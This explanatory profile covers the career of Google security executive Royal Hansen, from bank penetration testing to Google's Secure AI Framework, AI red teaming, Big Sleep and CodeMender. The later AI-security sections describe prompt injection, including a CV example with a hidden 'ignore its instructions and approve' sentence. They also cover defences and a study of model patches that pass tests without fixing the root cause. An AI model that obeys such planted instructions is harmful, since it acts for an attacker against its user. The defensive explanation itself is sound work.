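# Royal Hansen: from security work at financial firms to security leadership at Google

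## Who is Royal Hansen, and what did he do before Google?

Royal Hansen is a vice president of engineering at Google, where he led Privacy, Safety and Security, the central team that protects the company's products and the people who use them. He came to Google from the financial industry, where he had protected technology at Morgan Stanley, Fidelity Investments, Goldman Sachs and American Express.

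Most public information about Hansen's career before Google comes from Hansen himself, Google and the organisers of events where he spoke. Their accounts agree on his employers and the general kind of work he did, but they give almost no dates and differ on where his career began.

### Education and first job

Hansen earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Yale University as a member of the class of 1997, according to the student newspaper, Yale Daily News, and an MIT Technology Review event biography. He also completed a Fulbright fellowship, a US government grant for study abroad, at United Arab Emirates University. The MIT Technology Review biography lists his subjects there as information sciences and Arabic. Neither source includes the fellowship's dates or shows whether it came before his first job.

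Hansen has linked both halves of this education to his later work. In a March 2025 Brunswick Review interview, *On security, digital hygiene & the cobbler's children*, he recalled starting out as a software developer who had also studied the Middle East and had "a deep interest in world affairs". He called the move from writing software to securing it "a kind of natural evolution". The connection is plausible, since securing software means defending it against opponents that may include criminal groups and foreign governments, but he drew it more than 25 years after leaving Yale.

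Biographies of Hansen differ on his first job. In MIT Technology Review's version, he began his career as a software developer at Sapient, a technology consultancy. International Institute of Communications' *Royal Hansen* has nearly the same text. *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google*, a later biography for a congressional hearing in December 2025, omits Sapient and begins his career at @stake, a security start-up. *Royal Hansen* from RSA Conference, the organiser of a large security trade event, probably explains the difference. It says he "began his career in cybersecurity" at @stake, which would make Sapient his first job and @stake his first security job. This also fits Hansen's own recollection.

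### Selling break-ins to banks

@stake opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2000. It grew out of the L0pht, a group of hackers who had written a password-cracking program, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Symantec to Buy Security Firm @stake* (2004). The company sold later versions to system administrators, who could run them against their users' passwords and replace the weak ones. In its consulting business, people who knew how to break into systems did so for the owners.

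Hansen's job at @stake was "building a cyber-security practice in the financial services industry", according to his MIT Technology Review biography. In a consultancy, a practice is a group of staff who serve one kind of client. Hansen explains the work to outsiders with the 1992 film *Sneakers*, in which Robert Redford's team breaks into a bank at the bank's request to test its controls. He told Brunswick Review that @stake tried "to sell the services of basement hackers to break into banks" when the banks were building new websites and moving money through them.

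Security people call such a job a penetration test. The client agrees in advance which systems the testers may attack. The testers look for a way in, for example by guessing passwords or entering text that the program behind a web form cannot handle safely. They report what worked, and the client fixes the weaknesses, ideally before customers start to use the site. A red team is a group of specialists who attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Red teams often have a broader brief than penetration testers. They may pick a goal, such as making an unauthorised transfer, and try any route to it. Hansen returned to "the Robert Redford example" when he described the red team at Google.

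The firm offered more than break-ins. eWeek's *Whats @stake For Security Services* (2001) portrayed @stake's chief executive, Christopher Darby, as someone who saw security as a continuing process and doubted that a perfect solution existed. In its entry on USENIX's *Security '02 Vendor* (2002), a page for exhibitors at a research conference, @stake claimed to be the first company with an empirical model of the return on security investment. Such a model compares the cost of a protection with the losses it should prevent. A bank executive could use the result in a budget meeting, where it would carry more weight than a list of software flaws.

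Symantec, a large security software company, agreed to buy @stake in September 2004. Dave Aitel, a former consultant, told eWeek that @stake had seen "a ton of turnover" by then. The biographies mention the purchase but not whether Hansen still worked at @stake.

### Why the banks came first

Hansen says he stayed with banks "because bankers were the people who cared". In *Royal Hansen* (2022), a video interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol, he explained his choice more fully, borrowing the old line that robbers choose banks because "that's where the money was". Money had turned into computer records before medical files or factory controls did, so thieves could profit from a bank's computers early on. He also said that at a bank he could help keep ordinary citizens safe, since the bank ran the data centre, the website and the transfer.

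Fidelity, one of his later employers, provides some support for this. David Smith, then its vice president of application security, said in Dark Reading's *No code goes live at financial services firm* (2012) that the company began secure coding practices in 1997, around the time it first put web applications online. But @stake's clients included seven of the world's ten largest telecommunications providers as well as six of the ten largest financial institutions, Redmond Channel Partner reported. Banks cared about security early, but so did other companies, and a consultant serving banks would naturally have met the bankers who cared most.

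### Four financial firms

Immediately before joining Google, Royal Hansen was Executive Vice President of Enterprise IT Risk and Information Security at American Express, according to his MIT Technology Review biography. Before that, he was a managing director in technology risk at Goldman Sachs and its global head of application security, data risk and business continuity planning. Earlier, he managed enterprise IT risk, application security and disaster recovery at Morgan Stanley and Fidelity. The biography does not specify which of these two jobs came first or which duties belonged to each. Brunswick Review adds that he was a senior vice president at Fidelity.

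Hansen was probably at Goldman Sachs in late 2013 or later. FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial firms share information about security threats, asked several members to work out how they should check the software they buy. The resulting white paper, *Appropriate Software Security Control Types for Third Party Service and Product Providers*, lists "Royal Hansen, Goldman Sachs" among the ten members of its steering committee. The paper is undated, but it cites a survey of October 2013. Hansen told Brunswick Review in March 2025 that he had joined Google "going on seven years ago", which means about 2018. His job at American Express therefore fell between those dates and is unlikely to have lasted more than five years.

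Calcalist's *Google VP*, an interview in an Israeli business newspaper, reports that Hansen worked primarily at financial institutions "for seven years before joining Google". That is hard to reconcile with his own statement that he worked in banking for most of his career, since seven years is only a third of the roughly 21 between his Yale class and his arrival at Google. The newspaper may have counted only Goldman Sachs and American Express, the two firms it names. In that case he joined Goldman Sachs in about 2011, which is compatible with the white paper. Or the newspaper may have confused his time before Google with his time at Google, which was also about seven years. Hansen's version is safer to rely on, because four financial employers and a consulting job with banks are a lot to fit into seven years.

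Hansen's titles at Goldman Sachs suggest that he ran several large parts of the firm's technology risk function, but probably not the whole of it. In a financial firm, this function finds, measures and limits the harm that failures or attacks on computer systems could do to the business. *Tech Risk, Risk Practices and Controls Management*, a present-day Goldman Sachs job advertisement, describes a group of that name that detects intrusions, measures risk and helps developers build safer software. The group is under the chief information security officer, a post Phil Venables held for 16 years, according to *Testimony of Phil Venables*, which he gave to a Senate committee. Hansen's American Express title is broader, since "enterprise" here means risk across the entire company.

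### One payment feature, from design to recovery

Hansen's job titles are easier to understand with an invented example. Suppose a bank wants to let customers send money from its website to another person's account. Firms divide the work differently, but each function Hansen managed would be involved.

Application security means finding and preventing flaws in the software an organisation writes or uses, rather than guarding its networks. It starts before anyone writes code, with threat modelling. Staff draw the path that data will take, from the customer's browser to the system that holds the balances, and ask what an attacker could do at each step. For example, if the browser sends the bank the number of the account to pay from, a criminal could change that number and spend a stranger's money. To prevent this, the bank must design its server to check that the account belongs to the customer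 who has logged in. According to FS-ISAC's paper, design flaws of this kind often do more damage, and cost more to repair, than coding errors.

Once the code is written, someone has to review it, but according to the same paper, an ordinary code review improves quality and does little for security unless the reviewer knows what an insecure program looks like. Testers then enter values that no honest customer would, such as a payment of minus $100. A program that accepts this payment might take money from the recipient and give it to the sender. Finally, penetration testers log in as customers and attack the finished feature as a whole. Fidelity had made part of this process compulsory by 2012, when Smith told Dark Reading that all code had to pass a security review before adoption and that the firm's senior technology managers reviewed the status of every application each month. It is unknown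 whether Hansen was at Fidelity in those years, so the article is an example of this kind of work and not evidence of what he did himself.

Some of the software in the payment feature will come from outside the bank, and the FS-ISAC group recommended three controls for such software. The first is an assessment of how carefully the supplier develops software. The second is an automated scan of the finished program, which does not require the supplier to hand over its source code. The third is a policy on open-source components, the freely available building blocks that programmers reuse, so that the bank knows which of them contain known flaws. One member bank had found formal threat modelling at only about 15% of the suppliers in its first programme. The paper's guidance for assessors is that "Vendor attestation is never enough". The paper does not identify which member contributed which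 idea, so none of this can be attributed to Hansen personally, but it shows the kind of problem he was working on at Goldman Sachs.

Data risk concerns the information the feature collects: names, account numbers, amounts, and who pays whom. Someone must decide which employees may see it and how long the bank keeps it, and must keep copies out of less protected systems. In the Conversations with Bill Kristol interview, Hansen divided security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, so keeping the data secret is only part of the job. For a payment, integrity means that the bank's records show the same amount the customer sent.

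Availability involves business continuity and disaster recovery, which cover how a firm keeps working and restores its systems after an outage or attack. If a bank's data centre loses power between debiting the sender of a payment and crediting the recipient, disaster recovery staff need a second site with a recent copy of the records, a target for how fast it takes over, and a way to find the half-finished payments and complete each exactly once. Meanwhile, business continuity planners deal with the people affected, deciding, for example, which payments staff should handle by hand first and what the call centre should tell customers. Both groups rehearse because an untested plan may fail when it is needed.

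Compliance staff check the feature against the rules that apply to the bank and keep records of who reviewed the code, what the testers found, and who approved any exceptions. Hansen told Kristol that regulators examine banks on cybersecurity, so banks need these records. The congressional biography lists regulatory risk and compliance standards among his duties in finance.

Technology risk staff bring these findings together. If the tests leave one flaw that will take a month to repair and the launch is next week, they estimate how likely an attack is and how much it could cost. They may suggest a low payment limit until the flaw is repaired, and they make sure that the manager who accepts the remaining risk understands it and has the authority to accept it. Hansen later applied this thinking to AI policy, where he called weighing benefits against dangers "just risk management".

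He also took from banking some confidence in layers of control. A bank's chief information officer once told him, "I wouldn't know how to steal money from this bank", meaning that the officer could not sit down at a computer and do it unnoticed. Hansen tells the story to show that breaking into one machine is far from enough to move money. That is reasonable, but a senior manager's inability to steal is weak evidence that a skilled thief with inside help would fail.

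In one job after another, Hansen faced the question of how a large firm should organize these specialists. In *Introducing our new book "Building Secure and Reliable Systems"*, a post on Google's security blog, Hansen (2020) described companies that put hundreds or thousands of people under one security chief, and others that placed small teams inside each line of business. He wrote that security teams had largely concentrated on confidentiality, while other teams with other controls looked after integrity and availability. His job at Goldman Sachs had covered both kinds of work, since it combined application security and data risk with continuity planning. He had looked for a more formal treatment of the subject in his earlier roles, and when he arrived at Google he found colleagues already writing one.

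## What was his job at Google, and which teams did it cover?

Royal Hansen joined Google around 2018. Taken literally, his recollection in the March 2025 interview with Brunswick Review puts the date between March 2018 and March 2019. Google does not seem to have published a dated notice of his appointment.

In the same interview, Hansen said he moved because cybersecurity no longer mattered only to banks, and Google worked on everything from phones and AI to undersea cables, so he could contribute there to "security that would get into the water". His work at American Express had protected one company and its customers, whereas a better defence in Google's Chrome browser protects people whatever bank or hospital they use. He was recalling this years later, to a former colleague who used to accompany him to meetings with policymakers in Washington.

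### A predecessor and a series of titles

Hansen probably took over from Gerhard Eschelbeck, Google's vice president of security and privacy engineering. Google told 9to5Google that Eschelbeck led the information security team. He was still there in spring 2018, when one of his directors, Michał Zalewski, announced that he was leaving. Kovacs, in *Google, Twitter Security Chiefs Leaving Companies*, first reported that Eschelbeck was leaving too, then corrected the article. By November 2022, Eschelbeck had worked at Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company, and was joining another, Kodiak Robotics, according to Security Magazine's *Gerhard Eschelbeck named CISO at Kodiak Robotics*. The dates fit a handover in 2018 or soon after, but there is no public statement that Hansen succeeded him.

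Eric Grosse held the post before Eschelbeck and Hansen. He had Eschelbeck's title in 2013, and Google's new privacy director was to report to him, according to eWEEK's *Google's Privacy Team Getting New Leadership*. Google had therefore put privacy and security engineering under one executive well before Hansen arrived.

Hansen's title changed at least once. He was vice president of security engineering in April 2020, and by 2022 MIT Technology Review listed him as vice president of engineering for privacy, safety and security. An undated speaker page from SIFMA, a trade association for the US securities industry, calls him vice president of security. It says he drove "overall information security strategy" for Google's technical infrastructure, and MIT Technology Review describes the job in almost the same words. The longer title may therefore reflect a wider job, or only a new name for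 much the same one.

SIFMA's page also has the label "CISO (chief information security officer), Google Cloud" under Hansen's name. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the biography beneath it gives him a company-wide job and no other biography of him includes the Cloud post. Phil Venables, formerly Goldman Sachs's security chief, joined Google in 2020 and became Google Cloud's CISO, according to Google's *Phil Venables*.

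### The case for building security in

Hansen wrote the foreword to *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the 555-page handbook his new colleagues had been writing. He described policy committees and "Security Champions", who track security problems for a single unit, as examples of compromises between the large central security departments and the small dispersed teams he had seen elsewhere. He also asked whether security staff should run systems themselves or advise the people who do.

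His answer drew on site reliability engineering, Google's method of keeping services running. Software specialists called reliability engineers work closely with a product's developers to set a target, such as keeping the service available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If failures use up that allowance, new features wait while engineers make the service more stable. This gives the developers a reason to think about reliability from the start.

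Hansen saw the same situation in security. Security and reliability specialists both break and fix systems as well as build them, and developers often regard both as "roadblocks". He wanted security to be a "first-class and embedded quality of software", and he had seen companies try a "site security engineer" role modelled on the reliability one. He pointed out that the two jobs also overlap in practice, since reliability engineers help detect and respond to attacks on live systems.

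The comparison is persuasive about where specialists should sit, but less so about how to measure their success. Minutes of downtime are easy to count, but a capable intruder tries to stay unnoticed, so a month with no detected break-ins may mean that the defences worked or that they missed something. Nor could a manager sensibly set a monthly allowance for break-ins. Hansen did not address this difficulty, and he supported his view with experience rather than data.

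Hansen's job at Goldman Sachs had put security and continuity under one executive. In the foreword, he went further and argued that the engineers who build a product should deal with both throughout its life. He then led a large central team. Such a team can support this approach if it builds components, such as a login system, that every product team can use without becoming expert in them.

### What Privacy, Safety and Security does

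Google describes Privacy, Safety and Security (PSS) as the central engineering team that builds the underlying technology for keeping people safe online. Its work includes threat detection and analysis, counter-abuse, AI security technology, and the protection of privacy, identity and data, according to Hansen's biography for PRECISE Industry Day, a University of Pennsylvania event. Google seldom credits a particular product to PSS, so the examples here illustrate the kinds of work it does and may involve other teams.

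Threat detection means noticing an attack, and threat analysis means working out who is behind it and what they want. Google's Threat Analysis Group tracked hacking campaigns connected with the war in Ukraine and shared its findings with Ukraine and neighbouring countries, according to Google's *How we make every day safer with Google*. The company also extended Project Shield, its service for keeping websites online during attacks, to more than 200 Ukrainian government bodies, news outlets and other organisations.

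Counter-abuse means detecting and preventing misuse of a service, such as spam, phishing, fraud and fake accounts. Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to *Our latest scams survey sees changing online security habits* (Kotsovinos, 2025). Evan Kotsovinos is the Google vice president who appears to have succeeded Hansen at PSS. At that block rate, up to a million of every billion harmful messages could still get through. The percentage also doesn't measure how many legitimate messages the filter blocks by mistake.

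AI security technology includes using AI for defence and defending AI models themselves, which involves red-team attacks on them. Hansen told Brunswick Review that Google had built AI into its Play Store to detect malware in apps. Such a system learns what to look for from known harmful apps, so it may catch a new one that matches no earlier sample.

For identity, the clearest example is the passkey, which replaces the password. The user's device stores a secret key. When the user unlocks the device, perhaps with a fingerprint, it uses the key to answer a fresh challenge from the website without sending the key itself. The key works only with the genuine site, so a criminal who builds a fake login page gets nothing useful. People have been slow to switch, though. In the survey of Americans that Kotsovinos reported, over 60% of Generation X and baby boomers still signed in mainly with passwords.

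Privacy engineers try to limit the information a service gets about people while keeping the service useful to them. For Smart Reply to suggest answers to text messages, software has to process the messages. Smart Reply relies on what Google calls Protected Computing, a set of techniques that change how and where software handles personal data, for instance by keeping the processing on the phone.

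Google protects data inside the company with an approach called zero trust, in which being connected to the office network gives nobody special access. The system checks who is asking, whether their device is in good order, and the circumstances of the request. Hansen (2025) says in *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, his written evidence to a House of Representatives hearing, that Google developed this approach after Chinese attacks on the company more than 15 years ago. Some of what PSS runs, including zero trust, was therefore in place before he joined Google.

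### Which security teams were not his

Google has several other security teams whose work borders on PSS's. For example, a criminal gang might use Gemini, Google's AI model, to write fake invoices and then email them from Gmail accounts to a company that keeps its files on Google Cloud. PSS builds technology for counter-abuse work, which includes catching those accounts and messages, and other teams would probably handle the rest.

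Google Threat Intelligence would investigate the gang, its tools and its other victims. Sandra Joyce was its vice president when she wrote for the July 2025 newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. Its work overlaps with that of PSS, because Google also lists threat analysis among the duties of PSS.

Trust and Safety would deal with the rules the gang had broken. It sets standards for content and behaviour across Google's products, according to The Org's *David Graff*, a directory page about one of its executives. PSS builds technology, some of which can help enforce such rules.

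Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, has its own vice president of security, Four Flynn, whose staff might work on making Gemini harder to misuse. The two organisations cooperate. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*, by Kotsovinos and Flynn, announced AI security measures including a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in Google's AI products. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for such reports. Complaints about the content a model produces do not qualify and instead go through the product's feedback function to separate AI safety teams, which need details such as the model version to find the cause.

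Chris Betz became Google Cloud's CISO in 2026. He is responsible for the security of Google Cloud and its underlying infrastructure, and he also advises customers, he told Poireault (2026) in *Google Cloud's New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*. He still had the job in late November 2026, when Zorz (2026) interviewed him for *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*. His job comes closest to Hansen's because, according to Hansen's early biographies, Hansen was in charge of security strategy for infrastructure that also served business customers. How the two offices divided that responsibility is not public.

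A group in Google's government affairs department, the Privacy, Safety, and Security Center of Excellence, has the same name as Hansen's team. Kate Charlet leads it, according to *Kate Charlet*, a page from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The group's staff work on public policy, including children's policy and government access to data.

Google does not appear to have published the size of PSS. Zalewski led around 100 engineers in 2018, CyberScoop reported, and he was one of several directors, so the security organisation Hansen joined was already larger than that. Hansen's reporting line is not public either. One possibility is Jen Fitzpatrick, a senior vice president whose organisation's responsibilities include "protecting our users' online safety", according to Google's *Jen Fitzpatrick*. PSS would fit there, but the page does not list it as part of her organisation.

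### Did Hansen hand over the team in 2025?

Hansen probably stopped running PSS in 2025, though he kept using its name in his title. His biography for PRECISE Industry Day uses the present tense to describe him leading the team. It seems to have been revised later, because the version for the 2025 Warsaw Security Forum reads "Most recently, he led the Privacy, Safety and Security team" and adds a line about his continuing work on "safety innovations across Google". GovWare, a Singapore security conference, used the same wording for a session in October 2025. The change of tense and the added line make it unlikely that "most recently" was just a careless way to describe a current job.

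Kotsovinos was already signing himself "Vice President - Privacy, Safety & Security" in June 2025, though that title could have meant he was one of several vice presidents in the team. Delphi Economic Forum's *Evan Kotsovinos*, a 2026 speaker biography, describes him as vice president of the whole team and lists nearly the same duties as Hansen's biographies.

His career also resembles Hansen's. He worked at Morgan Stanley from 2007 to 2019 and then at American Express until he joined Google in November 2022, according to *Evan Kotsovinos*, a page from Eurobank, the Greek bank on whose board he sits. The two men could have met at Morgan Stanley, but Hansen had probably left American Express before Kotsovinos arrived.

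The strongest evidence against a handover is Hansen's testimony to Congress on December 17, 2025, in which he said, "I serve as Vice President of Privacy, Safety, and Security Engineering" and referred to "our team". A formal statement to Congress is stronger evidence than an old web page, but the biography submitted for the same hearing has the "most recently" wording. Hansen (2026) used the PSS title again in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* on February 27, although the newsletter's introduction calls him only "vice-president, Engineering".

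These documents are easiest to reconcile if Kotsovinos took over the daily running of PSS around the middle of 2025 while Hansen kept his title and moved to broader work on safety. The two may instead have shared the leadership for a time, with Hansen on the engineering side. Google does not seem to have announced either arrangement. Its undated author page for Hansen still lists him as the team's leader, but the company may not have updated it. No public record appears to give his exact position after February 2026.

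## How did AI security become part of the role?

One part of AI security is using AI to defend systems, as when a filter learns to recognise phishing emails. The other is defending AI systems themselves, for example by stopping an outsider from tricking a company's chatbot into revealing customer records. Google was already using AI for defence when Hansen arrived. Defending AI systems became a public part of his work in June 2023, when he helped announce Google's framework for it.

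### AI in Google's defences before chatbots

Hansen told Brunswick Review that Google had a security team "doing AI kind of in its current state" in 2011 or 2012. His account is secondhand, since he still worked in finance then. It is also imprecise, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, until 2017. He probably meant neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie both the AI of that period and today's. The date is plausible, since Townsend reported in SecurityWeek, a trade publication, that Google based its 2023 AI security advice on ten years of experience with AI in its own products.

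Besides malware detection in the Play Store, Hansen cites Gmail's defences against spam and phishing and Chrome's protection against malicious websites. Like the Play Store's system, a phishing filter typically learns from past examples, in this case messages people have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts how much weight the filter gives each clue, such as a link whose visible text does not match its destination. The filter then scores each new message, and the service blocks those that score above a threshold. When criminals change their methods, engineers add new examples and retrain the filter.

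Generative models have removed some of that labour. Hansen told Calcalist that staff can now write a policy in ordinary language, such as blocking scams that try to withdraw cryptocurrency, and the model looks for behaviour that fits it. He said the new models do this well even without large training sets and catch patterns "we hadn't even anticipated". He did not give an error rate, and a loosely worded policy could also catch legitimate messages.

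The newspaper adds that Hansen has been involved in AI "since the late 20th century". This may refer to his computer science degree, since the early jobs listed in his biographies were in software and security.

### The Secure AI Framework

Google announced the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) on June 8, 2023. Hansen and Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's security chief, wrote the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). Venables stressed "the basics" in an interview for Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023), and Hansen explained the whole framework on a podcast from Snyk, a software security company. Hansen was therefore one of SAIF's public sponsors, but this does not show how much of the framework he designed.

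The announcement named four risks. Someone might steal a model, plant false or harmful examples in its training data, or extract confidential information from that data. The fourth is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model follow their instructions, often hiding it in a document or email the model will read.

In his December 2025 testimony to Congress, Hansen listed SAIF's six elements in almost the same words as the announcement. To see what they involve, suppose the invented bank from the payment example adds an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their accounts.

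1. Extend existing security to AI. The bank guards the assistant's model and data as carefully as its other systems, and its staff learn about attacks specific to AI.
2. Extend detection and response. The bank monitors what goes into and comes out of the assistant, and incident staff know what to do if someone misuses it.
3. Automate defences. The bank uses AI to respond faster, since attackers will use it too.
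4. Make controls consistent. When the mortgage department builds its own assistant, it gets the same protections from a shared platform.
5. Adapt controls through constant testing. Incidents, customer feedback and red-team exercises lead to changes in the training data and the filters.
6. Assess the whole business process. The bank considers, for example, what happens if the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a payment has gone through.

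Automating defences means using AI to defend, so SAIF covers both jobs. Its last element is close to Hansen's work in technology risk at financial firms.

Hansen added a remark to the fifth element that was not in the 2023 text, saying that these are "exactly the techniques" Google has long used to defend Gmail, the Play Store and Chrome. The comparison fairly describes the cycle of testing and retraining. But the consequences of failure can be worse, because an assistant with access to payments could act on a bad message that a failed spam filter would only let through.

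Google calls SAIF a "conceptual framework", and its elements set no threshold that a system must meet. A security manager can use them to divide responsibilities, but adopting SAIF does not prove that an assistant is safe to launch.

### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Under SAIF's first element, Google compared prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, and suggested that organisations could adapt the older defences, "such as input sanitization and limiting". Hansen repeated this comparison when addressing Congress.

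SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose the bank's website has a box for a customer's surname. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the user types into a command that finds customers with that surname. An attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by a condition that is always true. The database treats the extra text as part of the command and returns every customer's record.

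The standard fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and supplies the surname separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value to look up. It then only searches for a customer whose surname matches the attacker's text.

Language models have no equivalent of that gap. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The model receives the request and the CV as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes, and predicts what comes next. A developer can label the CV as data and train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions. This makes an attack less likely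 to work, but nothing in the model enforces the boundary between instructions and data.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published this on December 8, 2025, nine days before Hansen's hearing. He called the comparison "dangerous" because it may lead developers to expect a complete fix. SQL injection is now rare on websites, but he thinks prompt injection may never be fixable in the same way.

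Some of the older defences also work for AI assistants. Just as a bank can limit a database account to reading records, it can let an assistant summarise emails without letting it send money. Limiting what the assistant reads leaves fewer places to hide an attack. Monitoring helps too, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to find wording that works. Sanitising, or removing or neutralising dangerous input, works less well because an attacker can rephrase an English sentence endlessly, while only certain characters can break out of a value in an SQL command.

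Google's comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection was unremarkable when first made. In 2023 the NCSC itself had suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Google also said only that adapted defences could "help". But by December 2025 the comparison was a poor way to explain prompt injection to legislators, because it left out the one defence that had largely solved SQL injection.

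Hansen gave a better account later in the same testimony. He described defence in depth, in which Google trains Gemini to ignore malicious instructions, checks the model's inputs and outputs, and adds guardrails to the surrounding system. He called this "an ongoing process" and did not promise to solve the problem, but he gave no figures for how often attacks succeed. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, and a cleverly worded email might fool both the model and an AI filter that checks its input.

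For that reason, David C puts more weight on limits that ordinary software enforces. He likes the rule that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger. He also credits researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH with one of the first major papers on preventing prompt injection through system design, so Google's own research was ahead of the comparison in its framework.

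### Red teams, a coalition and rules for agents

Google's AI Red Team works closely with its traditional red teams but has the expertise to attack AI models. Much of the testing is automatic. An internal Gemini team continually attacks Gemini, for instance by generating hidden instructions meant to extract sensitive information, and Google uses the successful ones in training. Hansen described this to Congress, and he had told Brunswick Review that Google was building small AI agents to attack its other models. He also said that red teaming for healthcare is very different from that for financial services. His accounts show that he knew about and promoted this work, but it is unclear which parts he managed because his "we" often means Google as a whole.

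His documented part in the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is smaller. This industry group develops shared standards and open-source tools for securing AI. Hansen said SAIF "became the basis" for it. Adkins and Venables (2024) announced the coalition on July 18, 2024, in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. Hansen also wrote the foreword to the handbook that lists Heather Adkins, a Google vice president of security engineering, as its first author. Another Google employee, David LaBianca, co-chaired the coalition's governing board at its launch, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Others Launch Coalition For Secure AI*.

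CoSAI's founding members included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which compete with Google in AI. Common standards help companies that buy models from several of them. CoSAI began with three projects: tracing where AI software and models come from, helping defenders decide what to invest in, and producing a checklist and scorecard for AI security. By December 2025, Hansen could list another project, on secure designs for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails or running programs.

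Google had addressed agents that October in its own framework, SAIF 2.0. In the announcement, Kotsovinos and Flynn set out three principles: an agent must have clearly defined human controllers, its powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning. If the bank's assistant could make payments, the bank might restrict it to payees the customer has used before, cap the amount, and log each step. The NCSC recommended a similar limit on powers two months later. Google also gave CoSAI the data from its map of AI risks. Hansen presented SAIF 2.0 to Congress ten weeks after its announcement, which he had not signed.

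### Four tiers of AI use

In the Brunswick Review interview, Hansen sorted Google's security work with generative AI into four tiers. The first was secure foundations, meaning SAIF and CoSAI. The second was everyday tasks, such as summarising emails and incidents or creating a ticket to track a problem. The third was secure coding, where security staff work with the developers of Google's coding agent so that it writes safer programs. The fourth, which he called "the frontier", was using AI to look for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them.

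The tiers depend on each other. Summarising emails exposes a model to prompt injection, because it has to read text written by outsiders. Google therefore needs the foundations in place before its security staff can safely use AI for routine work. The frontier also depends on coding, because finding a flaw only protects people once someone fixes it.

### Big Sleep and the search for unknown flaws

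Google's AI search for zero-days grew partly out of Project Zero, a research team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Hansen told Calcalist that "we founded it 15 years ago, after Chinese hackers broke into Google", but the date is wrong. *Announcing Project Zero* (Evans, 2014) introduced the team on July 15, 2014, about four years before Hansen joined the company.

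Hansen probably merged two events, since he told Congress that the Chinese attacks happened more than 15 years ago. The attacks may well have influenced the team's creation, but the announcement did not mention them. Evans cited the success of part-time research by Google employees and the use of zero-days against human rights activists and for industrial espionage.

Google DeepMind and Project Zero developed Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for such flaws. Hansen told Calcalist that, in general, the model builds a representation of the code and follows how data moves through it. It then examines the points where the program accepts input, tries unexpected values, and records what happens. Fuzzing, an older technique, also feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, but a language model can analyze the code to choose where to look.

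Google introduced Big Sleep in November 2024. Its best-known success was finding a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into many other products, in 2025. Malicious commands could make the program read memory it should not have accessed, and the flaw scored 7.2 out of 10 for severity, according to Techzine, a technology news site. The discovery was a joint success. Google's threat intelligence staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to exploit a flaw but could not identify it, and Big Sleep then found it. Hansen told Congress that Google reported the flaw for patching before attackers could exploit it.

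### CodeMender and the work of fixing

CodeMender, which Hansen called "Project Mender" in the Calcalist interview, is Google DeepMind's agent for repairing security flaws. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that by the agent's launch in October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Hansen is not among the people Popa and Flynn credit.

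CodeMender first looks for the cause of a flaw, using tools such as a debugger to examine the program as it runs. In one case, a crash reported as a memory error came from a mistake in how the program tracked nested elements in a file. The agent then writes and tests a patch, and another AI tool compares the old and new code for unwanted changes. CodeMender can also strengthen code before anyone reports a flaw. In libwebp, an image library that attackers had exploited to break into iPhones, it added annotations that make the finished program check its memory limits.

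Hansen told Calcalist, "I don't need a person for every security patch." Popa and Flynn were more cautious, writing that human researchers reviewed every CodeMender patch before submitting it. Hansen may have meant that people no longer had to write each patch, or may have been describing Google's internal systems.

A 2026 study gives good reason to keep the reviewers. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample was small, and the researchers did not test CodeMender, which has more elaborate checks. But any system that relies on tests to approve its own patches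 could make the same mistake.

Hansen had expected Google to offer these tools more widely, and on July 21, 2026, it opened a preview of CodeMender to customers. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), the new version can confirm a flaw is real by attacking a copy of the customer's software in an isolated environment. Developers still approve each patch.

The largest published results come from Chrome. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, according to *Stronger with every update* (2026), a July post by the Chrome security team. One bug found earlier in the year had been in the code for more than 13 years. SecurityWeek reported that Google had patched over 1,800 Chrome bugs in 2026 by the end of July.

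Big Sleep and CodeMender deserve only part of the credit, because the Chrome team had built a separate Gemini-based system to search the existing code. Google runs those two tools on code changes every 24 hours, and in May this blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users. It is not possible to tell from the number of repaired bugs how many remain. Because Chrome's code is public, attackers can study a fix before users receive it, so Google was testing two security updates a week to shorten the delay.

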